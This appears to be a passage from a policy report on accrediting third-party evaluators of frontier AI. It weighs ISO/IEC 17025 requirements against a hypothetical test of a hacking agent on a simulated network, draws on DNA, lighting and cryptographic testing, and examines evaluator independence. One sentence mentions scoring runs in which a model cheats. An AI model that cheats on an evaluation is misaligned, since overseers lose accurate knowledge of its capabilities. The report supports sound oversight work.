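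Under such an arrangement, a Californian developer could have its model tested in Seoul and use the report in London without a British body reassessing the Korean laboratory. The arrangement also extends beyond the International Network's ten members. China is not in the Network, but its accreditation body, CNAS, uses the same standard, published as *Accreditation criteria for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2018).

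Mutual recognition depends on accreditation bodies having assessors who understand the test. Most people experienced in testing AI agents probably work for developers, government institutes or a few evaluators. An accreditation body might therefore have to borrow its assessors from an applicant's clients or competitors.

### Impartiality, staff and equipment

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to identify risks to its impartiality and to remove or minimise them, but it doesn't require the laboratory to be independent of the product's maker. ANAB notes that the standard applies to any organisation that performs laboratory activities, so even a developer's internal team could get accreditation for the network test if it protected its testers from commercial pressure. The contracted evaluator could probably meet this requirement now, for example by keeping staff away from models in which they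 have a financial interest. Accreditation wouldn't determine who chooses and pays the evaluator.

The laboratory must also define the competence each job needs, authorise people to do the job and monitor their work. For hacking skills, the evaluator could use ISO/IEC 19896-3, a standard on the competence of security evaluators. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) reports that assessors recommended training in line with that standard to TELIGENCIA Labs, an accredited cybersecurity laboratory in Tunisia. TELIGENCIA staff co-wrote the case study.

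Elicitation has no comparable qualification. Someone may be very good at breaking into networks and poor at getting a language model to do it. The evaluator could set its own exam, in which staff have to bring an old open-weight model up to a known score before they test a client's model. But if every evaluator sets its own exam, some may authorise much less skilled people than others.

This is a serious difficulty because the tester's skill affects the score. The evaluator could reduce the effect by fixing the prompt and scaffold, but would then underestimate any model that needs different ones. It could instead require a set amount of effort, such as forty staff hours and at least twenty prompts. Assessors could confirm that staff worked the forty hours, but not whether a more skilled team would have found more capabilities.

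The equipment requirements are easier to meet. For the network test, equipment includes the servers, the simulated machines, the scaffold and the program that checks for success. The evaluator must show that these all work and that it controls changes to them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbering every version of an evaluation and recording the exact code behind each result. A careful evaluator could do this today. It should also check the simulated machines before and after each attempt, because signs of faults appeared in up to 40% of a model's failed attempts in the Network's 2025 exercise.

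The model is harder to control. The Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities", for instance because they compress the weights or misconfigure the software. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator can't confirm which checkpoint it tested, and its report would have to make clear that the developer identified the checkpoint.

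Some evaluators also use a language model to grade results. UKAS (2026), in a bulletin issued jointly with the German accreditation body DAkkS, distinguishes static models from models that keep learning, which may need continuous validation while in use. If a provider updated a hosted grader without notice, the evaluator using it would have much the same problem. An earlier UKAS bulletin, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, explains how existing requirements apply to AI tools and adds no new ones. An evaluator would therefore have to validate a grader as it would any other software.

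### Traceability without a unit of capability

An accredited laboratory can usually trace its measurements to a recognised reference. For example, it calibrates its thermometer against a more accurate one, which another laboratory has calibrated against a better one, and so on up to a national standard. An AI evaluator can similarly trace its measurements of elapsed time, but hacking ability has no unit, and no measurement institute keeps a model whose hacking ability it has certified.

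ISO/IEC 17025 allows for tests whose results can't be traced to the international system of units. The laboratory can instead use a certified reference material, or a clearly described method that people accept as suitable for the purpose. Tests for toxic metals in soil, whose results depend on the extraction method, already work this way. The lack of a unit therefore doesn't rule out accreditation for AI tests, but it makes the lack of an agreed method more serious.

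Measurement institutes have started to work on references for AI. BMTA, a British association for measurement and testing, reported in February 2026 that the National Physical Laboratory would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement. In the United States, NIST's AITE programme could eventually produce trusted reference scores. But PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST warned against drawing strong conclusions from early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. AITE starts with image analysis, so it does not yet give evaluators a reference for testing hacking agents.

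### Validating a method the laboratory built itself

A laboratory that adopts a published standard method has to verify that it can carry out the method properly. A laboratory that designs its own method also has the harder job of validating it, which means producing evidence that the method is fit for its purpose. The evaluator built the network test, so it has to validate the test.

Parts of the validation are straightforward. A human expert can complete the attack to prove it is possible. Models with a known difference in ability should get different scores, and if they don't, the network is too easy or too hard. The evaluator can also raise the token limit. If the success rate keeps rising, 50 million tokens is too few to show the best the model can do.

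It is much harder to show that a model that takes over the simulated network could also take over a real one. Real companies may have staff watching for intruders, and their networks vary widely. The evaluator could compare its results with authorised attacks on real networks, but few owners would agree to let an AI agent attack their systems. The evaluator could instead report only that the model can take over this simulated network. That claim is easy to validate, but it would be less useful to a regulator.

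In-house methods also limit how much accreditation can reduce disagreement between laboratories, because each accreditation confirms that a laboratory carries out its own method well. If five evaluators validate five different network tests, an accreditation body could reasonably find all five evaluators competent even though their results conflict.

### Records, uncertainty and routine checks

Record-keeping is probably the easiest requirement for an AI evaluator to meet. ISO/IEC 17025 requires records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. The Network recommends keeping the full logs of both the model and any AI judge, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. With those labels, assessors could check whether the laboratory had run the test several times and reported only the best score. Even with good records,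 a test may be impossible to repeat if the developer has withdrawn the model.

The evaluator can calculate only part of the uncertainty in its result. If the agent succeeds in one of ten independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Ten successes in 100 attempts would narrow that to between 5% and 18%. Both intervals account only for chance variation between attempts on this one network. The agent might do far better or worse on a network with different weaknesses, and more attempts on the first network wouldn't reveal that.

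Statisticians can estimate this second kind of uncertainty when a test has many items. NIST's publication AI 800-3 applies generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models can treat test questions as a sample from a larger set. The evaluator has only one network, so it would have to build several more before it could use this technique. Where a rigorous calculation is impossible, ISO/IEC 17025 accepts an estimate based on theory or practical experience, but nobody has much experience of how agents' results vary between networks.

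The standard also requires regular checks that results remain valid. The evaluator could keep a frozen open-weight model as a control and test it every month, as chemists do with a stored sample. If the model reached step 12 of the attack on average in spring and step 16 in summer, the network, the scaffold or the serving software must have changed, because the weights did not.

The Tunisian cybersecurity laboratory's experience suggests that interlaboratory comparisons will need some adjustment. Its procedure used E_n, which divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty, but its own results were pass or fail and had no uncertainty attached. It had taken part in one comparison with another laboratory and had no plan to join more. It was still accredited, which shows that accreditation can accommodate tests based on judgement, but also that a laboratory can be accredited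 while using a check that doesn't suit its work.

### Reports and decision rules

ISO/IEC 17025 distinguishes between test results, statements of conformity and opinions. "One of ten attempts succeeded" is a result. "The model meets the legal definition of being able to break into a network" is a statement of conformity. "This model would help criminals attack small firms" is an opinion. Accredited laboratories may give opinions only through authorised staff, and must label them as opinions.

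A statement of conformity needs a decision rule, which sets out how the laboratory turns a result and its uncertainty into a verdict. The laboratory might agree with its client that at least one success in ten attempts means the model can do the task. A model with a true success rate of 10% would then have a 65% chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Two laboratories that ran the same test perfectly, with the same rule, would contradict each other 45% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35).

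With fifty attempts each, they would contradict each other only about 1% of the time. But because a "can" verdict requires only one success, more attempts also make that verdict much more likely. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would have about a 40% chance of a "can" verdict with fifty attempts, compared with 10% with ten.

Laboratories can also choose how to treat uncertainty near a limit. Suppose a law limits the agent's success rate to 30%, and the agent succeeds in 25 of 100 attempts. A simple comparison puts the model under the limit. A more cautious rule adds a guard band, which requires the result to be under the limit by more than its expanded uncertainty. That uncertainty is about 9 points here and the result is only 5 points under, so the laboratory couldn't declare the model under the limit. ILAC's guidance on decision rules, G8, covers both. Unless the law specifies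 the rule, a developer could look for an accredited laboratory willing to use the simple comparison.

The case study of the Tunisian laboratory shows how much decision rules can change a report. In a draft assessment of a connected product against 41 security provisions, nearly all the verdicts were ambiguous. A review with structured decision rules changed 37 "inconclusive" verdicts to passes, and the study's index of ambiguity fell from 0.976 to 0.049. All 37 changes favoured the client, and a study of one laboratory can't show whether another would have passed the same provisions.

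Assessors also criticised the laboratory for using checklists that in effect let clients declare their own compliance, which is not the same as a finding by the laboratory. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by repeating a developer's description of its safeguards as if the evaluator had tested them.

### When methods change faster than the scope

Accreditation bodies move slowly compared with AI. According to BMTA, UKAS was already developing accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems in July 2024. It granted the first one in January 2026. In Germany, TÜV-Verband's *Standortfaktor Akkreditierung* says that procedures take too long and that new standards, including one on AI management, lack transition rules. TÜV-Verband represents testing and certification companies, which want faster and cheaper accreditation, but the British dates also suggest that setting up accreditation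 in a new field takes well over a year.

An AI testing method can go out of date in less time than that. AISI's estimates of what the best models can do rose sharply when it increased the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. An evaluator whose scope fixed the lower limit would have had to keep using a poor test or run a better one outside its accreditation.

Flexible scopes could help, because they allow a laboratory to change its methods within agreed limits without asking the accreditation body first. The German metals research institute fem, which is accredited for about 200 procedures, is allowed to switch between editions of the same standard methods. That wouldn't be enough for the evaluator, because its method has no published standard. But the broadest of DAkkS's several categories of flexible scope allows a laboratory to modify methods and develop new ones.

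With a scope that broad, the assessors would mainly examine how the evaluator approves its own changes. If the evaluator rewrote its scaffold every quarter and the assessors visited every two years, it would use eight versions between visits, and they might study two of them closely. The evaluator would need strong internal rules. For example, it could run the old and new scaffolds on the same frozen checkpoint and publish the difference, so that readers could compare this year's scores with last year's.

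Flexible scopes help laboratories keep up with new models, but they could also increase disagreement between laboratories' results. Two evaluators that began with the same method could each make sensible changes for two years and end up with tests that aren't comparable. Regular interlaboratory comparisons would show whether this was happening.

### Candidates for an agreed method

A published method would spare evaluators much of the validation work and give assessors a common method to check. NIST and the International Network have produced the most relevant documents for language models.

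NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST appears not to have published a final version, and the Network's document still linked to the draft in July.

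In its comments on the draft, Princeton University argued that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and that evaluators should also measure reliability. In the network test, for example, an agent that succeeds in one attempt in ten on every network has the same average score as an agent that always succeeds on one network in ten and fails on the others, but the two pose different risks.

The Network's July 2026 document gives more detailed advice on elicitation, but it leaves out most of what the evaluator needs. The evaluator's test is agentic, and the document excludes agentic evaluations because they raise further questions about scaffolds, reliability and the isolated environments in which agents run. The evaluator also built the test itself and has a client who wants to know what the result means, but the document doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results.

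Some of the advice would still improve the test. The Network recommends using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. Separating the two sets avoids inflated scores, but makes the final score less precise when there are few items. A laboratory with 96 hacking tasks that kept a quarter for the final score would have 24. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, twice as large as with all 96. The Network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. An evaluator that tests on a single computer network can't make this split.

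The document's guidance is also mostly that evaluators should record and justify their choices, rather than make specific ones. Two laboratories could follow it carefully and still use different temperatures, reasoning settings and prompts. Assessors could check that each had documented its decisions, which would make differences in results easier to explain but wouldn't prevent them.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including the AI 800-2 draft, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of the same practices.

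In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise how laboratories test generative AI, according to TechNode Global. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* says the aim is to make results more reproducible and comparable, which accreditation needs. The standard may take a long time to complete. An earlier part of the same series, an overview of AI system testing, took more than five years, according to ETRI, the Korean research institute that led the work.

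NIST has continued to publish drafts on other kinds of evaluation. One from August 2026, AI 200-2, was open for comment when NIST (2026) announced it. According to ANSI's *NIST seeks comments on new AI evaluation framework* (2026), it helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That may suit a company choosing a product, but it would give laboratories more freedom to measure different things. In November, NIST opened a draft on uplift studies for comment until 22 February (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). These studies measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

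### AI tests that laboratories already have in their scopes

Laboratories can already get accredited for some simpler AI tests. Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector* reports that a university laboratory in Korea added ISO/IEC TS 4213 to its KOLAS accreditation scope. The standard specifies how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which sort items into categories such as healthy and diseased tissue. The laboratory's scope covers 22 standards, most of them on software, data quality and functional safety.

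Testing a classifier suits accreditation much better than testing a hacking agent does. The laboratory gives the classifier examples with known answers and scores its errors with published formulas. A second laboratory with the same classifier and data should get almost exactly the same figure, and neither has to work to elicit the classifier's best performance.

Other published procedures have similarly narrow aims. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists standard ways to assess the robustness of neural networks and image recognition services, and an Indian standard for rating fairness. China has gone further for language models with a national standard, *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which gives metrics and methods for testing how well large models understand and generate content. A laboratory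 could in principle add this standard to its accredited scope, but it would still need a separate method for testing a hacking agent.

Labels and company names don't reliably show what a laboratory's accreditation covers. KOLAS lists a company called AIWORKX as accredited from February 2026 to February 2030 under "Electrical Testing", but that label doesn't show whether its scope includes any AI tests. A Chinese laboratory, CTTL, gave a car website's model a "Multi-modal LLM Capability Certificate", according to CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform*. Laboratories can issue certificates without accreditation, so a regulator would need to check the scope of the laboratory's accreditation. The Korean laboratory at Dong-Eui University also received a separate designation from an industrial AI certification forum, along with six other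 organisations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Designated*.

Singapore uses the word "accreditation" for two separate schemes. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC-SINGLAS 001* (2026) sets out the national laboratory scheme, which follows ISO/IEC 17011, ISO/IEC 17025 and the requirements for mutual recognition. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, planned to start accrediting AI testing firms in the third quarter of 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

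AI Verify Foundation's free *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* checks firms' technical skill, finances, track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore. It covers tests of generative AI applications, such as a bank's chatbot, but not tests of dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. The published criteria refer to a Singaporean testing guide and don't mention ISO/IEC 17025, so other countries' accreditation bodies would not be obliged to recognise the accreditation.

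The programme's accreditation lasts only 12 months, which is a clear advantage in a fast-moving field. Firms must show at each renewal that they are still competent, and the foundation can update its requirements at the same time. Annual reassessment would be expensive under a full ISO/IEC 17025 scheme, but an accreditation body could reassess only the methods that had changed.

None of these examples covers the evaluator's network test. The Korean laboratory shows that Kalkar and colleagues overstated the lack of accreditation for evaluators of AI classifiers, but they still seem right about evaluators of the most capable models.

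### Inspectors, certifiers and auditors

Much of what people call AI assessment isn't laboratory testing, and accreditation bodies use other standards for it. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists accreditation standards, and the table shows the five most relevant to AI. The examples of accreditation are hypothetical.

| Standard | Who it covers | An AI assessment that would fit |
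|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Measuring how often an agent takes over a simulated network |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining a developer's security measures on site |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Checking a claim in a developer's risk report |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certifying that one version of a model meets stated requirements |
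| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditing how a developer manages AI risks |

Inspection relies more openly on professional judgement than testing does. If experts spend two weeks looking for weaknesses in a model's safeguards and choose each step based on the last, ISO/IEC 17020 may suit their work better than ISO/IEC 17025. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to verification, because METR started from the company's claims and checked whether the evidence supported them. An organisation that did testing, inspection and verification would need accreditation for each.

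A product certifier would rely on the laboratory's results but make a larger claim. The certifier needs a scheme that specifies the requirements, the tests and what happens when the product changes. DAkkS is helping to write ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing such schemes for AI, and expects it to be published in late 2027. Frequent model updates would be a particular problem for an AI certification scheme.

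Auditing of AI management systems is further along. Auditors check whether an organisation follows ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing the development and use of AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets additional requirements for the auditors. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened accreditation to these auditors in February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. In Britain, UKAS accredited its first such auditor, the standards company BSI, after a pilot programme, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026).

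An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could easily mislead a regulator who wanted to know what a model can do. The auditors might confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing hacking ability, keeps records of the tests and assigns someone to review them. They wouldn't run the network test themselves, and a developer whose tests used far too small a token budget could still pass.

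## What accreditation has achieved where laboratory results already carry legal weight

Courts and regulators in other fields have relied on accredited laboratories for decades. Their experience suggests that accreditation is a good reason to trust a laboratory's records and the basic competence of its staff. It has done much less to ensure that the laboratory's methods work, or that two laboratories reach the same conclusion from the same data.

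### Lighting: most laboratories agreed

In 2013 an international programme exploring a global accreditation scheme for lighting laboratories had 110 laboratories measure the light output, colour and electrical properties of LED lamps and light fittings. *110 Labs in World's Largest Interlaboratory Comparison of LED Test Labs* (Ohno, Nara and colleagues, 2015) reports that most of the laboratories agreed as closely as expected. A few were extreme outliers, which the organisers attributed to problems meeting the test method's requirements. Those laboratories would not have known about their problems without taking part.

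An assessor could easily miss a fault of this kind. A laboratory may have a good written procedure and a valid calibration certificate and still get wrong readings because stray light reaches the sensor. AI testing bodies have similar faults, and comparisons can reveal them in the same way. In the International Network's 2024 pilot, a comparison with other institutes led Singapore's team to the parsing problem behind its low GSM8K score.

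The lamp laboratories' close agreement probably doesn't carry over to AI testing. Light output has a recognised unit, and the laboratories had a common test method to follow. A lamp's light output also doesn't depend on the technician's skill, whereas a skilled tester can get a model to perform better. The comparison also couldn't show that the common method measured the right thing. If the method had ignored how quickly lamps fade, all 110 laboratories could have agreed and still given buyers no information about fading.

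### DNA mixtures: the same data, different conclusions

A DNA mixture is a sample that contains DNA from more than one person, such as a swab from a gun that several people have handled. Analysts look at sites in the genome where people carry different variants. One person has at most two variants at each site, but a mixture often has more, and the analyst has to work out which ones came from the same person.

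NIST ran two studies, MIX05 and MIX13, of how laboratories interpret DNA mixtures. It sent every participant the same electronic data, so most of the differences in their results came from interpretation. *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (2018) reports that 69 laboratories interpreted two-person mixtures in 2005, and 108 interpreted five mock cases in 2013, with up to four people or more complicated relationships between them. Most of the laboratories in the first study and all of those in the second were accredited, according to *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Coble and Butler, 2015), a talk to the board that accredited almost 90% of America's accredited DNA laboratories.

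When analysts conclude that someone's DNA could be in a mixture, they usually report how unlikely it is that an unrelated person would fit the evidence by chance. For the smaller contributor to one of the 2005 mixtures, seven laboratories that used the same data gave figures from one in about 435,000 to one in about 1.2 quadrillion. Six of the seven were accredited, including those with the highest and lowest figures, and the unaccredited laboratory reported the middle figure.

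Some of this spread arose because the laboratories calculated different things. Two reported how rare the contributor's deduced profile was, while others reported how many people they couldn't rule out. But even those two differed by a factor of about 5,000. Signal thresholds also affected the results. One laboratory counted fairly weak signals and resolved all 13 sites, while another required signals twice as strong and fully resolved only two. On an easier mixture, in which the person of interest had left most of the DNA, the laboratories with the highest and lowest figures nearly agreed.

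The 2013 results also depended heavily on difficulty. The table shows how many of the 108 laboratories included or excluded some of the people in the mock cases.

| Mixture | Person compared | Really in it? | Included | Excluded | Inconclusive or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, equal shares | Accused man | Yes | 108 | 0 | 0 |
| Two people, 3.5 to 1 | Smaller contributor | Yes | 106 | 0 | 2 |
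| Three people, little DNA | Largest contributor | Yes | 72 | 0 | 36 |
| Three people, little DNA | Smallest contributor | Yes | 15 | 32 | 61 |
| Three people, little DNA | Uninvolved suspect | No | 1 | 73 | 34 |
| Four people, equal shares | Uninvolved suspect | No | 74 | 7 | 27 |

The last row comes from a mock bank robbery in which the evidence was a ski mask. Of the 108 laboratories, 74 (69%) wrongly included a suspect whose DNA wasn't on the mask. The chance they gave of a random person fitting the evidence ranged from one in 9 to one in 344,000. A second opinion would have given this suspect little protection. If a court had picked two of the laboratories at random, there would have been a 47% chance that both included him, and only a 9% chance that one included him and the other excluded him.

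That 69% is not an error rate for real cases, because NIST designed the mixture to be misleading and constructed the suspect's profile to overlap with the other profiles. Some participants also skipped the technical review that a real report would get, while others took more care than usual. But the laboratories all had the same data and could call the evidence inconclusive, as 23 of them did for the whole mixture.

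Laboratories still differed when they were given the same settings. For the mixture with shares of 3.5 to 1, NIST told them which signal thresholds to use. In 61 reports that used the same broad statistical approach, analysts handled one ambiguous site in four different ways. About a fifth left it out, for example, while about a third chose a single interpretation. Two AI testing bodies with identical token budgets could likewise differ over how to score a run in which the model cheated.

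A few laboratories had several analysts interpret the mixtures separately. In the ski mask case, five of the ten analysts at one laboratory found the evidence inconclusive, three excluded the uninvolved suspect and two included him. At another laboratory, all 25 analysts called it inconclusive, and the study's organisers credited this agreement to training and technical leadership. At a third, the eight analysts had the consistency that a quality system is supposed to produce, but all of them wrongly included the uninvolved suspect and gave the same statistic.

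### How a laboratory could pass its audit

Coble and Butler described a call from a laboratory director during an accreditation audit. An auditor had questioned how the laboratory interpreted mixtures, because its analysts were letting the suspect's profile guide their reading of the evidence. The laboratory was following its protocol, and when told that the practice was scientifically unsound, the director replied, "I don't care because I can still pass my audit!"

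In 2013, the two laboratories a Los Angeles prosecutor used, one run by the police and one by the sheriff, were getting different results from DNA mixtures, although both were accredited. Only the sheriff's laboratory applied a threshold meant to flag signals so weak that part of a person's profile might be missing.

ISO/IEC 17025 already required laboratories to validate their methods for the intended use, so the gap was partly in how auditors checked that they had. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a NIST review, describes audits under the FBI's quality standards. Auditors record whether a laboratory has done certain kinds of study, such as precision or mixture studies, but have no way to assess how reliably the method performed in them.

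Laboratories could validate a method on easy samples and then use it on hard ones. Coble and Butler warned against using tests of simple two-person DNA mixtures to justify conclusions about complex ones. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake if it validated its method on short capture-the-flag tasks and then used it to report whether models could take over a company network.

Butler and colleagues found that DNA proficiency tests mostly used samples from one person, or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. A laboratory could do well on them for years without showing that it could handle the samples on which laboratories disagree. An AI proficiency scheme would need some tasks as hard and ambiguous as those behind the findings regulators will use.

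Outsiders also lacked the information to judge for themselves. Several laboratories said that accreditation assessors had already reviewed their validation studies, and invited NIST to inspect the studies privately. NIST declined because the public would then have to trust NIST's reviewers instead of the laboratories. AI evaluators will find it harder to publish their validation data because they have to keep some test tasks secret.

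### A competent laboratory and a valid method

DNA analysis had well-tested methods for simple samples, but some other forensic methods had never been properly tested. In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reported on seven methods in which examiners compare two samples, such as fingerprints or bite marks, and judge whether they came from the same source.

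PCAST distinguished the validity of a method from the validity of its use in a case. A method has "foundational validity" if studies by several groups have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and have measured its error rate. It has "validity as applied" if the examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case. Accreditation mainly provides evidence about the examiner and the laboratory. PCAST concluded that neither accreditation nor proficiency testing nor long experience can substitute for evidence that the method itself works.

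PCAST's slide summary, *Forensic Science in the Criminal Courts*, says that such practices "don't actually test the method". It reports that three of the seven methods had no empirical tests, two had clear evidence of reliability, one had a single properly designed test, and one was reliable within a range that was still in question.

In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, and found that 11% of the matches paired hairs from different people. The examiners may have followed their procedure correctly every time. Records and supervision wouldn't have revealed the problem, because finding it required a test with known answers.

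NDAA (2016), an association of American prosecutors, objected that PCAST wanted validation studies done by people without a stake in the outcome, yet several of its own members had such a stake. That is a fair concern to raise about any review body, though prosecutors also have a stake in keeping forensic evidence usable. Even if NDAA was right about the members, the validation studies would still be missing. PCAST (2017) replied to its critics in an addendum that experience and judgement alone can never establish that a method is valid.

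Kalkar and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and several accredited laboratories test it with a multiple-choice virology quiz. Even if they all administered the quiz perfectly and got the same high score, that wouldn't prove the model can notice a novice's mistakes or explain how to fix them. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists for a question, and propose that research bodies and measurement institutes run the validation studies.

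For forensic methods that depend on judgement, PCAST recommended "black-box" studies, in which many examiners decide many cases with known answers and researchers count the errors. An organiser could do the same for AI by planting abilities in test checkpoints and counting how often evaluators wrongly report that a model lacks them. If evaluators missed none in 59 independent trials, the organiser could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). AISI's full set of long runs costs about $9,600 per model, so the computing for 59 trials would cost about $566,000, which a government programme could afford. The error rate would apply only to abilities similar to the planted ones.

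### Cryptographic modules: official results and software updates

Cryptographic testing is closer to AI testing because the tested item is often software that its maker keeps changing. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data or manages keys. American federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use modules validated under a federal standard called FIPS 140. NIST and a Canadian government agency have run the validation programme since 1995.

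The vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against published requirements and sends its report to the programme. Government staff review the report and question the laboratory where necessary. The module is validated only if they are satisfied, and they then add it to a public list that specifies the version and computing environments covered. Under a similar arrangement for AI, one public body could notice when two laboratories interpret a requirement differently.

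In the early 2020s, vendors often waited more than a year after the laboratory had finished for the second step, the government's review. A wait like that would make many AI findings useless. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after the British and American institutes tested its predecessor, Kimi K3.

The old validation doesn't automatically cover an updated module. If a change doesn't affect security, the laboratory can confirm this through a reduced process. Limited security changes require some retesting, and major ones require a full new validation. An agency may therefore have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a repaired version that the programme hasn't yet validated.

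AI regulators could use similar tiers, but sorting updates into them would be harder. An engineer can often show that a change to a module's user manual or display doesn't affect its encryption. But when further training changes a model's weights, nobody can tell from the weights alone whether its hacking ability has changed, so an evaluator would have to run at least a short set of tests after every update.

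A laboratory can also test a cryptographic module correctly against a flawed standard. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output, which would let them break encryption that relied on it. The generator remained an approved option, and laboratories were responsible for checking conformity to the standard, so they could still properly pass a module that implemented it correctly. NIST did not advise against using the generator until 2013, after press reports that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened it.

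### Whether immature methods are a reason to wait

Supporters of early accreditation for AI evaluators can reply that established fields, such as DNA testing, also began with immature methods. PCAST recounts that people hailed DNA testing as infallible in the late 1980s, when laboratories still lacked validated procedures for deciding whether two patterns matched or estimating how likely a chance match was. After a New York court rejected DNA evidence in 1989, scientists from inside and outside forensics worked together on better methods. DNA analysis of samples from one person became the "gold standard" of forensic science.

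This history is a good argument against dismissing AI testing just for being new. It supports accreditation less strongly, because PCAST attributes the improvement to research that followed a public failure in court. A laboratory accredited in 1988 for carefully following its own procedure would still have been using an unreliable one.

The problem also returned when laboratories took on harder samples. In the 1990s they needed thousands of cells, as in a visible bloodstain, but they can now get a DNA profile from a few skin cells. More sensitive tests pick up more mixtures of different people's DNA, and by 2015 Coble and Butler thought much of the American field was "using a 1992 statistical tool on 21st century data". AI evaluators face the same difficulty on a much shorter timescale.

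Comparisons helped the DNA laboratories improve, even while their methods were immature. The 2005 results influenced national guidelines in 2010, and the 2013 results encouraged laboratories to adopt software that uses more of the information in a profile. But progress was slow, and the 2013 study still found great variation three years after the guidelines. In 2016 PCAST found good evidence for some of the new programs only on mixtures of up to three people in which each person supplied at least 20% of the DNA. In 2024 Butler and colleagues considered such software the best available tool, but noted that analysts using it can still report different values because they make different assumptions.

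AI testing bodies therefore have reason to start comparisons before methods are settled. Accreditation could follow in stages. Kalkar and colleagues suggest first basing designation on what a public authority can already verify, such as expertise and quality management, then requiring validated methods as they become available.

People may read too much into an early certificate. According to Butler and colleagues, jurors and other decision-makers often have great confidence in DNA results, partly because laboratories have shown that they agree on good samples from one person. Someone who doesn't know how much harder it is to interpret a mixture of several people's DNA could easily extend that confidence to mixtures. AI evaluators might likewise earn their reputation on tests with hidden flags, where a program can check the answer, and then report on biological weapons, where experts have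 to judge the answer. An accreditation body could reduce this risk by accrediting each evaluator only for the kinds and difficulty of task on which it has validated its method.

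## Who chooses, pays and admits the tester, and whether a finding can be checked

A laboratory that tests drinking water usually has many clients, and anyone who doubts its result can send a second sample elsewhere. Accreditation works best under these conditions. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to manage risks to its impartiality, but an evaluator of advanced AI may depend on a few developers for access to models and sometimes for income. The evidence behind its findings may stay inside the developer's offices, where no second laboratory can examine it.

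### How developers bring in evaluators

CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems for the companies that create them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluations typically happen because a developer has agreed to or commissioned them. Developers can also turn away government institutes. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September 2026.

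In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much closer access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to "embedding" them in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same with employee-level access, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. It acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay for the work directly,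 although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet.

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had earlier announced a joint business group with Accenture, Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and products that the two companies would sell together. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies use the models it will test. An alarming finding could damage that business even if Anthropic never objected to it.

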